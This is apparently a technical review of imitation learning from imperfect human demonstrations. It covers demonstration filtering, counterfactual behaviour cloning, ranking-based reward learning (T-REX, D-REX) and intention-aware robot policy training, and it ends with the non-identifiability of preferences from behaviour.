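Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, judge a demonstration by what it does to the trained policy. They train a policy on all the data, run it between 25 and 100 times, and mark each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate

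influence of a demonstration = average over runs of (outcome × how much the demonstration encouraged the actions in that run)

The program uses the network's gradients to estimate how its action probabilities would shift if a demonstration counted slightly more in training, so it doesn't have to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low score, even if it looks smooth.

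In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the person slid the bin into place, and in 40 they picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID selected the training data, the success rate rose to 84–88 per cent.

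In another test, the arm had to pull a book off a shelf without dropping a second book stacked on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a single book and a horizontal pull, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that created this association, and the policy's successes rose from 11 to 21 out of 25 attempts.

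On the nut task, Agia and colleagues (CUPID) found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while Hejna and colleagues (DemInf) found that filtering improved it. The CUPID experiment used a diffusion policy, which can represent several different actions in one state, while the DemInf experiment used a simpler network that inconsistent data probably harms more. The experiments also differed in their inputs and amount of data, so we can't be sure that the type of policy explains the conflicting results. But a team should test a filter with the policy it intends to use.

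Selecting data also helps powerful models. π0, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training, did much better when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on the selected data than on the full sets. They had selected the data using a smaller policy, which reduces the computation needed. CUPID doesn't determine how many demonstrations to delete, though, and its best results depend on choosing roughly the right number.

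### What a filter can throw away

The bin test also shows how a quality score can remove a useful strategy. DemInf rated the pick-up demonstrations as worse because their movements varied more, so it did not shift the data towards them, and the resulting policy kept sliding the bin. CUPID avoided this only because its trial runs used the bin with the altered weight. With the original bin, sliding would presumably have succeeded, and CUPID would have had little basis for favouring the rarer strategy. A team that can't test under the conditions the machine will face should keep some examples of every successful strategy, including those that look clumsy.

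Filters can also delete examples of people recovering from mistakes. Suppose someone heading for the café turns north by mistake, walks back and then takes the direct street. The walk takes eight steps, so a filter that keeps only the shortest walks will delete it. If no other recording shows a return from the northern corner, a machine that ends up there by accident will have no example to follow.

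It would be better to delete the mistaken move north and keep the move back. Behaviour cloning allows this because it learns from separate state–action pairs. The person's correction is fairly good evidence that the move before it was a mistake, whereas a low predictability score could just mean the step was difficult. Deleting a whole recording is safer when other recordings show the same strategies and recoveries.

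### Correcting the recorded action

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, keep every recording but allow that the person may have meant a slightly different action. Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one as a possible intention. It then looks for a policy that chooses confidently among these possibilities. Training minimises

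− Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s), summed over every recorded pair (s, a) and every action a′ within Δ of a

Here π is the policy, and π̂ is the same policy with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 within the allowed range. For each recorded pair, the sum equals

(spread of π̂) − log(probability that the policy picks an action within Δ of a)

The spread is the entropy of π̂. The formula therefore rewards a policy for staying near what the person did and concentrating its probability there, wherever in the range the chosen action falls. At Δ = 0 the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

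Sagheb and Losey illustrate this with a simulated teacher whose correct actions form a V-shaped graph, with random noise added. Behaviour cloning produces a more complicated curve because it follows the noise. With a moderate Δ, Counter-BC recovers something close to the V. If Δ is too large, Counter-BC flattens the V into a straight line.

Counter-BC smooths out small errors but does not identify and discard large ones, and Δ also determines how a large error affects the policy. Suppose four drivers in the same state steer 9, 10, 11 and 18 degrees, and the 18 is a mistake. Cloning with squared error steers 12 degrees, the average. With Δ = 5, any angle from 13 to 14 degrees is within range of all four recordings, so Counter-BC favors those angles, and the mistake has more influence than it had on the average. With Δ = 2, no angle is within range of all four. If the policy can represent separate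 choices, its best option is to steer about 10 degrees three quarters of the time and about 18 degrees the rest of the time.

It also assumes that everyone is trying to show the same policy. When the drivers steer 30 degrees left or right of an obstacle, driving straight into it is within a Δ of 30 of every recorded action. An engineer should therefore separate the strategies before correcting the actions.

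In the main human test, 20 people each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and drew random samples of five sizes, from 200 to 3,200 state–action pairs. They trained and tested every method ten times at each size.

Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with behaviour cloning, a version of ILEED, or a method that favours the most common actions (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also took less time per hit. They did not move the arm less per hit than the ILEED robot, but only because the ILEED robot barely moved and often missed. ILEED was at a disadvantage because it normally uses the identity of the person who made each recording, which Sagheb and Losey withheld.

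All 50 trials used data from the same 20 people, so the p-values apply to repeated training on this data and are weaker evidence about a new group of teachers. The study also didn't include a filter such as DemInf, so it doesn't show whether correcting demonstrations is better than deleting them.

Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a small Δ and increasing it while performance improves. This requires trial runs, although the training itself does not. In simulations with data from the same 20 people, performance rose with Δ and then fell, and too large a value can make Counter-BC worse than ordinary cloning.

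### Learning from which recording is better

Filtering and correcting still produce a machine that imitates people. If someone can say which of two recordings is better, the machine can instead learn a reward that explains the comparison. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, do this with a method called trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, or T-REX. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

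P(B is better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R is the total learned reward of a trajectory. If B scores 5 and A scores 2, the formula gives B a 95 per cent chance of being preferred. The formula is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. T-REX adjusts a neural network's rewards until the formula makes the known rankings as probable as possible, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

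Ranked demonstrations can reveal a goal that is best met by something nobody demonstrated. Suppose three people take the park route to the café, but two of them wander around near home first, so the walks take 12, 10 and 8 blocks. Someone who wants a quick trip ranks the shortest walk best. A reward of −1 per block fits this ranking, and the best walk under that reward is the direct street, which none of the three took. A learner that only imitates would at best copy the eight-block walk.

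But the same ranking also fits a reward that penalises only the blocks away from the park. Each of the three walks passes six blocks of park, so the totals are:

| Walk | −1 for every block | −1 for every block away from the park |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks | −12 | −6 |
| 10 blocks | −10 | −4 |
| 8 blocks | −8 | −2 |
| Direct street, never shown | −6 | −6 |

Under both rewards, neighbouring walks in the ranking differ by two points, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probabilities for the whole ranking. But the direct street is the best walk under one reward and no better than the worst recording under the other. More rankings of park walks wouldn't show which reward is right, but one comparison that included the direct street would.

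Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. The learner saw the screen with the score hidden. The final policy beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored zero and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

Results were more mixed with recordings from novice human players. Given correct rankings, T-REX clearly beat the best human recording in three of five games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In a separate test, paid workers watched videos of the agents' demonstrations and ranked them. Their rankings agreed with the true scores for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

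Ranking may not even require a judge. For three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings by when the agent had made them, assuming that later attempts were better. In most tests, the results were comparable to those from true rankings. The puzzle recordings are also dated, so a learner could try the same with people. It would have to rank each person's recordings separately, and it would wrongly favor later attempts by anyone who got tired or picked up a bad habit.

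### Making rankings by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate rankings without a judge or a history of practice. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. It clones a policy from the demonstrations.
2. It runs the clone many times, replacing a fraction ε of its actions with random ones. In the Atari tests, ε ranged from 0.02 to 1.
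3. It ranks every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. It gives these rankings to T-REX, which learns a reward and trains a new policy.

If crashes become more common as noise increases, the learned reward will penalise crashes. The machine can then crash less often than the person did. The table compares each method with the best demonstration it received. The two papers used different demonstrations, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

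| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |

Both papers report the best of three training runs, but a user without access to the true score couldn't tell which run was best. The huge Q*bert scores are also poor evidence of the demonstrators' intentions, because the T-REX policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, and the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned to reward long games without a clear winner, presumably because the better demonstrations had lasted longer.

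The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

demonstrator's suboptimality > (shortfall from imperfect training) + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the last term is 2 points. The walker who loses exactly 2 points on the way to the café therefore wouldn't meet the condition even with perfect training. A learner can still beat a good demonstrator, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

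D-REX relies on noise making behaviour worse. Pan and colleagues object that this may not hold in more complex tasks. It also fails for systematic mistakes. D-REX can learn from noise that random fumbling is bad, but it tends to reward an error that the person makes every time. If a walker passes the park on every trip out of habit, the clone will do the same, and random moves will carry it away from the park. The less noisy runs then pass the park more often, so D-REX may assign the park a high reward.

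Even when noise does make behaviour worse, a ranking gives only the order of the trajectories, although performance might collapse between 10 and 20 per cent noise and barely change between 60 and 90 per cent. Self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), which Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay introduced in 2020, is designed to capture these differences. It fits an S-shaped curve of reward against noise, which gives each noisy trajectory a score as well as a rank. REPRESENT later extended this procedure to several strategies. Both methods start from a reward inferred from the demonstrations, so a habit that all the demonstrators share can skew their results too.

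### Learning from attempts that failed

Failed attempts often show what someone was trying to do. The T-REX paper by Brown and colleagues describes a 2011 method by Grollman and Billard that learns only from failures. Someone first has to sort the attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. The method then locates the goal somewhere between the two groups.

*Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) used ordinary videos of mishaps in which annotators had marked the moment when things went wrong. A network trained to recognise whether a short clip came before, during or after that moment was right 77.9 per cent of the time. A network first trained on a large labelled set of mostly successful actions, then trained further on the same task, was right 64.0 per cent of the time.

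Recognising a failure is easier than identifying the goal behind it. Epstein and Vondrick asked people to describe the goal and what went wrong in about 8,000 videos, and reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object. A simple decoder got all three words right 3.3 per cent of the time with their network's features and 1.4 per cent with random features. Compared with random features, the network's features raised accuracy on verbs from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent, but hardly changed it on objects (44.8 to 45.0). These figures combine descriptions of goals with descriptions of failures, so they don't separately measure how well the network inferred goals.

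Epstein and Vondrick also tried to "auto-correct" failures. Their program changes the network's internal description of a video as little as possible until the network classifies every moment as intentional, then searches for real videos that resemble the corrected version. Because the program borrows its technique from adversarial attacks, which use tiny changes to fool a classifier, it could easily change the label without describing anything a successful person would do. To guard against this, the program also requires the sequence to remain coherent over time.

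This research is a reason to keep failed recordings and, if possible, to mark the point of failure. A person who drops a cup on the way to a shelf has still shown where they wanted to put it, although a cloned policy shouldn't copy the failure.

### When people make different mistakes

An imitator can sometimes outperform its teachers without any rankings. Suppose a chess position has one good move and three bad ones. Many weak players each find the good move 40 per cent of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three. A model trained on all their games will give the good move a probability of 40 per cent and each bad move 20 per cent. If it always plays the most probable move, it will play the good one every time.

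Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in real games. They trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1,000. When they made it strongly favour its most probable moves, it played at a rating of about 1,500. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues note a milder form, in which a clone slightly outperforms a single demonstrator whose mistakes are close to random. The effect may also explain why the method that favours the most common actions occasionally beat Counter-BC when Sagheb and Losey's simulated teachers usually acted correctly but sometimes chose at random.

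The effect disappears when people make the same mistake. If the weak players still find the good move 40 per cent of the time but all choose the same bad move otherwise, the model will play the bad move every time and do worse than any of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on players rated up to 1,500, and it did not show the same improvement over the players it learned from. They attribute this to less variety in those players' games.

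## Training a policy with inferred intentions: effects on learning speed and generalisation

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what the person did next. In *intention-aware training*, the model must also predict what the current stretch of behaviour is for. If the walker in the café example has a letter to post, the model should output both "go north" and "to reach the letterbox" at the front door. Engineers usually arrange this by adding a term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

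total loss = action loss + λ × intention loss

The weight λ sets how much a wrong intention counts. Intention labels exist only for the training recordings, so the trained policy must infer the intention from its ordinary inputs.

Labelling demonstrations with inferred intentions could help because two people may reach a letterbox by different movements, and a shared label lets the model learn what those movements have in common. But the model also has to learn more from the same recordings, and if a label is wrong, it learns something false.

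"Better learning" can mean several things here. *Learning speed* is how much training a policy needs to reach a given success rate on fixed data, *data efficiency* is how many demonstrations it needs, and *generalisation* is how well it copes with situations unlike those in the recordings. A higher success rate in unfamiliar situations does not necessarily mean that a policy is less sensitive to change. Suppose a policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time in familiar situations and 50 per cent in unfamiliar ones. A second policy that scores 80 and 60 is better in both, but its success rate still falls by 20 points when the situation changes. A third that scores 70 and 60 is less sensitive to change, because its success rate falls by only ten.

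### Intention labels on the puzzle recordings

Kim, Lee and Kim tested their labels, which tag each action with the popular states, or shared grids, before and after it. They used a Decision Transformer, a neural network that processes a trajectory as a sequence and predicts the next element. Each step consists of the grid, the action and a number from 0 to 1 for the reward still to come. They also gave the network object features, which group neighbouring cells into shapes.

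| Intention labels (all with object features) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.59% |
| The same dummy label for every action | 84.12% |
| Labels drawn at random from unrelated puzzles | 1.10% |
| Labels from popular states | 89.44% |

The real labels raised accuracy by 5.85 points and removed over a third of the errors. The dummy label added only 0.53 points, so the gain doesn't come from having an extra quantity to process.

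Without object features, the labels lowered accuracy. Kim, Lee and Kim conclude that a network needs to represent objects before it can use intentions. This is plausible, since "move the rectangle to the corner" is hard to learn from a grid of separate cells.

The 1.10 per cent is harder to explain. A network should learn to ignore a label that carries no information, as it evidently did with the dummy. Accuracy near zero suggests that the network relied on the label to choose its actions. It is also unclear whether the network receives the label during a test. Kim, Lee and Kim write that the label is unavailable and the network has to infer it, but Kim, Choi and colleagues, in the dataset paper, list intention among the network's optional inputs. This matters because each label includes the grid at the end of the stretch, so a network that received the correct label during a test would have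 part of the answer.

It is also unclear whether the test puzzles were new. Each of the four test sets contained 2,000 "augmented" tasks, which are variants of existing puzzles, and Kim, Lee and Kim don't say whether they kept any original puzzles out of training. It seems they didn't, because each label stands for a pair of grids from a particular puzzle. The network picks from a fixed list of labels, so an entirely new puzzle would need labels that aren't on the list. The 89.44 per cent is therefore best treated as accuracy on variants of familiar puzzles. The experiment doesn't establish that generalisation improved, although Kim, Lee and Kim describe the result that way.

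Training with the labels took more samples and more time, although Kim, Lee and Kim don't say how much more.

### A robot policy that infers what a movement is for

*Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models. Its method, Intention Distillation (INDI), uses labels that a second model generates from the demonstrations.

1. A vision-language model, the teacher, receives about 1.6 seconds of a demonstration with the instruction and a rough summary of the arm's movement. A prompt asks it what the segment accomplishes.
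2. The program saves the teacher's internal activations, taken from halfway through its layers while it processes this material. These lists of numbers serve as the intention label.
3. The robot policy receives only its usual inputs: the current camera image, the instruction and the position of the robot. Training pushes eight slots in the middle of its action network to match the teacher's activations.
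4. The later layers use the slots to predict the movement. They also predict features of the image at the end of the segment and of the teacher's sentence about its purpose.

A network could match the teacher's activations and then ignore them when choosing a movement. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues cut the later layers off from the image and the instruction in about half of the training samples, so that this information has to pass through the slots. In those samples they also swap in the slots from another example and apply a penalty:

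penalty = max(0, 0.05 + loss with the right intention − loss with the swapped one)

If the loss is 0.30 with the right intention and 0.32 with the swapped one, the penalty is 0.03. The penalty is zero when the swapped intention raises the loss by at least 0.05. After training, the policy runs without the teacher.

Lee and colleagues added INDI to GR00T-N1.7, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. They trained both versions on the same 53,192 recordings of a real robot arm and tested them on SimplerEnv-Bridge, a set of four simulated tabletop tasks:

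| Task | GR00T-N1.7 | With INDI |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Carrot on plate | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Stack one cube on another | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| Aubergine in basket | 36.0% | 96.0% |
| Average | 64.3% | 84.7% |

The aubergine task accounts for 15 of the 20.4 points gained. The average gain on the other three tasks was 7.1 points, and with a different base model, π0.5, the gain across all four was 6.5. About seven points is therefore a better guide to INDI's effect than 20.4. The averages come from three rounds of testing, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training.

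### Whether the labels cause the gain

INDI changes the network as well as the labels, so Lee and colleagues ran several controls on the same tasks. These figures come from a single round of testing, so the baseline differs slightly from the one above.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.5% |
| Slots with nothing to match ("free latent") | 57.0% |
| Slots that match the image at the end of the segment | 68.0% |
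| Slots that match the teacher's activations, without the other predictions | 76.0% |
| Full INDI | 85.5% |

The extra slots alone didn't help, and predicting the future image helped less than predicting the teacher's interpretation. But the free-latent version also lacked the swap penalty, so its score understates what the slots could do without a teacher. The free-latent version is more fairly compared with a version of INDI that keeps the teacher's labels but drops the penalty, which scored 74.0 per cent. These two versions differ only in whether the slots have to match the teacher, so the labels account for about 17 points.

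The labels help little unless the policy has to use them. When Lee and colleagues removed both the swap penalty and the restriction on direct access, success fell to 65.5 per cent, only four points above the baseline. The full policy does use its inferred intention. Replacing the relevant part of that intention with the average from another task cut success to 45.2 per cent, while using the average from the correct task left it at 84.5 per cent. When given an intention from a late stage of the spoon task, the arm skipped the grasp, moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper.

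Labels from a poor teacher can be worse than none. With the general model Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, the policy succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time, seven points below the baseline. Success was 73.5 per cent with Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.5 per cent with Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a version of that model with further training on the physical world. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5's activations were almost the same for every segment, and that most of the small variation was between recordings rather than within them. A policy could therefore match the activations fairly well without learning anything about what the arm was doing. A team can check a teacher's activations for this pattern before training a policy.

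Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IGRD*, use a much simpler intention: the main direction of the movement, plus "grasp" or "release". They aim to learn from videos of people as well as from robot recordings, since "move forward, grasp" can describe a hand or a gripper. The method first learns to represent the changes in a video that the words don't explain, such as the background and lighting. It then holds that part fixed and learns compact codes for the remaining change, which should mostly be the action. The policy predicts the intention in words, then the codes, and finally the robot's movement.

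They removed one part after another and measured success on the simulated LIBERO tasks:

| Version | Average | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Without predicting the intention in words | 89.6% | 83.1% |
| Also without a penalty on overlap between scene and action codes | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| Also without separating action from scene | 71.1% | 58.3% |

Removing the words is the most direct test of intention-aware training here, because the rest of the method stays the same. Removing them lowers performance by 1.7 points, which is close to what chance could produce with 2,000 test runs per version.

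The 16.6-point fall in the last row is much larger, but it is probably weak evidence about the effect of intentions, because that change removes the whole two-stage procedure, including the ordinary task instruction that also guides it. UniVLA, an earlier method that separates task-related changes from irrelevant ones, scored 88.1 per cent after the same preliminary training, slightly better than the 87.7 per cent IGRD scored with the separation but without its two other parts. Separating action from scene evidently matters a great deal, but a method can do it about as well without IGRD's labels.

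### Learning speed

No experiment has yet shown that intention labels themselves make a policy learn faster, and Kim, Lee and Kim found the opposite. Lee and colleagues report only final results, so it is unclear whether INDI reaches a given success rate in fewer updates. Each update takes longer with INDI. For the same number of updates, training GR00T on three Nvidia B200 processors took about 19 hours with INDI and 17 without, and training π0.5 on the tabletop recordings took about 29 hours with INDI and 23 without. The teacher also has to process the recordings once before training.

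The most encouraging learning curves come from MINT, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, introduced. MINT splits each short run of robot actions into slow and fast components, much as one can split a sound into low and high notes. It represents the run by a series of discrete codes called tokens. During training, the first token alone has to reproduce as much of the movement as it can, and later tokens fill in what is missing:

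loss = Σ λ_k × ‖F − F_k‖, summed over the levels k of detail

F is the true movement, written as a list of frequency components, and F_k is the reconstruction from the first k levels. Slow components usually make up most of a movement, so the first token, which Huang and colleagues call the intent token, comes to represent the movement's overall shape. The policy predicts this token first and then adds the detail.

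The small MINT model was trained from scratch, while the large one includes a pretrained vision-language model. The table shows success at different points in training. ACT is a standard imitation method, also trained from scratch.

| Training iterations | ACT | Small MINT | π0.5 | Large MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 0% | 39% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 21% | 43% | 64% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 43% | 84% | 78% | 90% |
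| 10,000 | 65% | 95% | 89% | 97% |

Large MINT did as well after 4,000 iterations as π0.5 did after 10,000. The two start from the same vision-language weights, but they generate actions differently, and MINT needs a separate training stage to learn its tokens. Huang and colleagues also tested MINT with ordinary instead of frequency-based reconstruction. On long tasks, the frequency-based version finished at 93.4 per cent and the ordinary version at 87.8 per cent. They give no learning curve for the ordinary version, so it is unknown how much of the speed-up comes from the intent token.

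In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such comparisons can be. They fixed the number of training samples and used each one for either the action loss or an auxiliary loss. The auxiliary target was either a compact code for how the image changes or the features of a later image. They did not test intention labels, but the research on intentions lacks the controls they used.

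On LIBERO, Shen and colleagues trained one policy half on actions and half on predicting future images, using features from a video model called Wan2.2. Halfway through training, it succeeded 97.35 per cent of the time, while a policy trained only on actions reached 93.20 per cent. A control that had the same network and extra image features, but used every sample for the action loss, reached 97.15 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent speed-up came from the network and its inputs.

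On CALVIN, where a simulated robot has to carry out up to five instructions in a row, the target itself did make a difference. The table shows how many instructions the robot completed on average when the future-image features came from another video model, V-JEPA 2:

| Training updates | Half the samples on future images | Matched control, actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.09 | 3.32 |
| 40,000 | 4.43 | 3.81 |
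| 50,000 | 4.27 | 4.01 |
| 60,000 | 4.45 | 4.09 |

The mixed policy needed half as many updates to reach the control's final level, partly because the control was weak. An action-only policy without the extra image features completed 3.97 instructions after 30,000 updates and 4.31 after 60,000. The experiment also matched the number of samples but not the computation, so it doesn't show that training took less time.

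An auxiliary target can also badly disrupt learning. When the target was features from an image model called DINOv3 and three quarters of the samples were on future images, the robot completed only 2.15 instructions, compared with 4.25 for the matched control. Intention labels might speed up learning or disrupt it, so a test would need matched controls and several checkpoints, as in this study.

### Data efficiency

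The main evidence that intention labels reduce the number of demonstrations needed comes from RoboCasa Kitchen, a set of 24 simulated household tasks. With 100 demonstrations per task, INDI raised GR00T's success rate from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent. A published version of GR00T had scored 70.8 per cent, but it was trained on 3,000 demonstrations per task.

Lee and colleagues present the larger model only as a reference, because it wasn't trained in the same way. The comparison also makes any method that gains a few points look better than it should, because extra demonstrations helped so little on this benchmark. Going from 100 to 3,000 demonstrations, nearly five doublings, added 6.7 points, or about 1.4 per doubling. At that rate, it would take 23 times as much data to gain 6.2 points. On a task where each doubling adds five points, the same gain would take only 2.4 times as much.

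INDI was trained on only one amount of data, so the result shows that it makes better use of 100 demonstrations, but not how many demonstrations it saves. A proper test would train both versions on several amounts of data and compare how their performance changes. The demonstrations were also machine-generated, so they don't show whether intention labels help a learner get more out of people's uneven attempts.

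Huang and colleagues tested MINT by taking the intent tokens from a single demonstration of a new task and fixing them in the policy, which then generated the finer movements from its camera image. They compared this with fine-tuning an ordinary MINT policy on the same demonstration and with replaying the recorded movements directly.

| New situation | Replay | Fine-tuned policy | Intent tokens from the demonstration |
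|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 28% | 42% | 90% |
| Familiar task, new layout | 12% | 8% | 68% |
| Longer sequence than in training | 4% | 0% | 72% |

The poor results for replay show that the intent tokens do more than play back a recording. But the policy that used them had an outline of the correct movement while it performed the task, whereas the fine-tuned policy had only a written instruction. The results are good evidence that one demonstration can specify a task to a policy that already has the necessary skills, but they don't show that learning those skills takes fewer demonstrations.

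Xia and colleagues try to replace scarce robot recordings with videos of people. On four real-robot tasks involving directions, such as moving the right-hand lemon back, adding human videos raised IGRD's success rate from 73.8 to 85.0 per cent and UniVLA's from 60.0 to 65.0 per cent. Each figure comes from 80 attempts, too few to establish that IGRD benefited more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels and got the direction of movement right in 82.4 per cent of a checked sample. Professional annotators then checked all the labels and corrected the wrong ones.

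### Generalisation

On a real robot, INDI raised success in familiar and unfamiliar conditions by similar amounts. People controlled one pair of robot arms to guide another through four tasks, recording 100 demonstrations of each. Lee and colleagues then tested the policies with the training objects, with new objects that served the same function, and with unrelated items added to the scene.

| | Baseline | With INDI |
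|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 71% | 76% |
| New objects | 62% | 68% |
| Unrelated items in the scene | 53% | 62% |
| Points lost with new objects | 9 | 8 |
| Points lost with unrelated items | 18 | 14 |

INDI did somewhat better than the baseline in all three conditions, averaging 68.7 per cent against 62.0. With 600 attempts for each policy, luck in the test runs is unlikely to explain this gap. The evidence that INDI reduces sensitivity to change is much weaker. New objects lowered both policies' rates by almost the same number of points. With unrelated items present, INDI's rate fell by four points less than the baseline's, but each rate comes from 200 attempts, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

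INDI improved success most on the two longer tasks. In one of them, the robot had to pass an object from one hand to the other, open a drawer, put the object inside and close the drawer. Success rose by an average of 10.7 points on this task and 7.3 on the other long task, which involved stacking cubes from two bins. On the two short tasks, it rose by 4.7 and 4.0. An inferred intention may help the policy move on to the next stage. The cube task fits this explanation, because the two policies did about equally well until they had to fetch the second cube. In the drawer task, though, INDI was already 20 points ahead at the first grasp.

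MINT provides better evidence of a smaller drop. Huang and colleagues trained policies on LIBERO and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, background, layout, instruction wording and the robot's starting position, and adds image noise. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, was the strongest baseline in their main comparison.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Points lost |
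|---|---|---|---|
| Large MINT | 98.3% | 80.1% | 18.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 71.4% | 24.0 |
| Small MINT | 97.1% | 69.5% | 27.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 65.0% | 31.9 |

All four policies did well under familiar conditions, so their differences on LIBERO-Plus mostly reflect how well they handle changed conditions. Large MINT lost the fewest points, but small MINT, which has the same kind of intent token, lost more than OpenVLA-OFT, which has none. The token therefore can't fully explain large MINT's smaller drop, and the larger model's pretraining probably contributes. Large MINT also did worse than π0.5 when the robot started in an unusual position, scoring 42.4 per cent against 50.3.

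Training on more varied recordings, from LIBERO-Plus itself, narrowed large MINT's lead over OpenVLA-OFT from 8.7 percentage points to 3.4. Large MINT then scored 84.1 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT 80.7.

CALVIN tests a policy in a room it hasn't seen. After training in three other rooms, IGRD completed an average of 4.02 out of five instructions, and UniVLA completed 3.80. Xia and colleagues don't report results for the three training rooms, so IGRD may be the better policy in every room. The CALVIN results of Shen and colleagues have the same limitation. Both groups would need to test the same policies in the training rooms to measure how much a change of room affects performance.

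### Labels that describe what happened

The methods' labels mostly describe a movement or its result, although they are meant to capture why someone made the movement. Lee and colleagues prompt INDI's teacher to give the "outcome that the behavior accomplishes or clearly progresses toward". In Wu and colleagues' recording, a robot accidentally pushed the blue moon and completed the task. A teacher following INDI's prompt would probably label that push as intended. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that INDI cannot represent or revise a wrong intention, and that they used only successful demonstrations.

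MINT's intent token has a similar problem. MINT separates slow movements from fast ones, so it can treat a hand tremor as a detail. But a long, smooth reach for the wrong cup would go into the intent token, because the reach determines the overall shape of the movement. IGRD takes the intention behind the first step of the café walk to be just "move north". With the puzzle labels, a popular wrong answer counts as something people were aiming for.

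A policy trained on any of these labels can therefore learn both to describe a detour and to reproduce it. None of the experiments tests whether the policy leaves out movements that didn't serve the person's goal, although leaving them out is the main reason to infer intentions from imperfect demonstrations. The reported gains may come from a more useful internal representation of the task, which would also help a policy trained on flawless demonstrations.

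The paired good and bad recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues collected would be a reasonable starting point because their faults are known. One could train the same network with real labels, shuffled labels or no labels, on four amounts of data, and repeat each combination five times, for a total of 60 training runs. Saving the policy at regular intervals would show how fast it learned, and testing it in both familiar and altered scenes would show how much its performance dropped when the scene changed. At about 18 hours each, as for GR00T, the runs would take 45 days on the machine that Lee and colleagues used, so it would be sensible to try a much smaller policy first.

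## Testing whether the inferred goal is right

A learner can predict a person's every move and still be wrong about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little even a perfect fit proves. The learner in their argument already knows what the person would do in every state, so further recordings could teach it nothing. It only has to split this policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if

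p(R) = π

### Three explanations of the same walk

Suppose the person always takes the park route to the café. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The person plans perfectly. Their reward function gives a point for each move they actually make, such as turning north at the front door, and nothing for any other move.
- The person plans as badly as possible, always choosing the move with the lowest score. Their reward function takes away a point for each move they actually make.
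- The person wants nothing. Their planner produces this walk whatever the reward function is.

Watching the person in another town could distinguish between two values for the park, but not between these three explanations, because all three reproduce the person's whole policy, including what the person does in that town.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Any program that outputs a fitting pair can also generate the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the three explanations above, so the programs for all three are close to the shortest possible length. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest score also takes very little code, so a learner that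 found the true explanation still couldn't use simplicity to choose it over its opposite. The inverted skill labels posed the same problem, because they fitted the recordings as well as the correct labels did.

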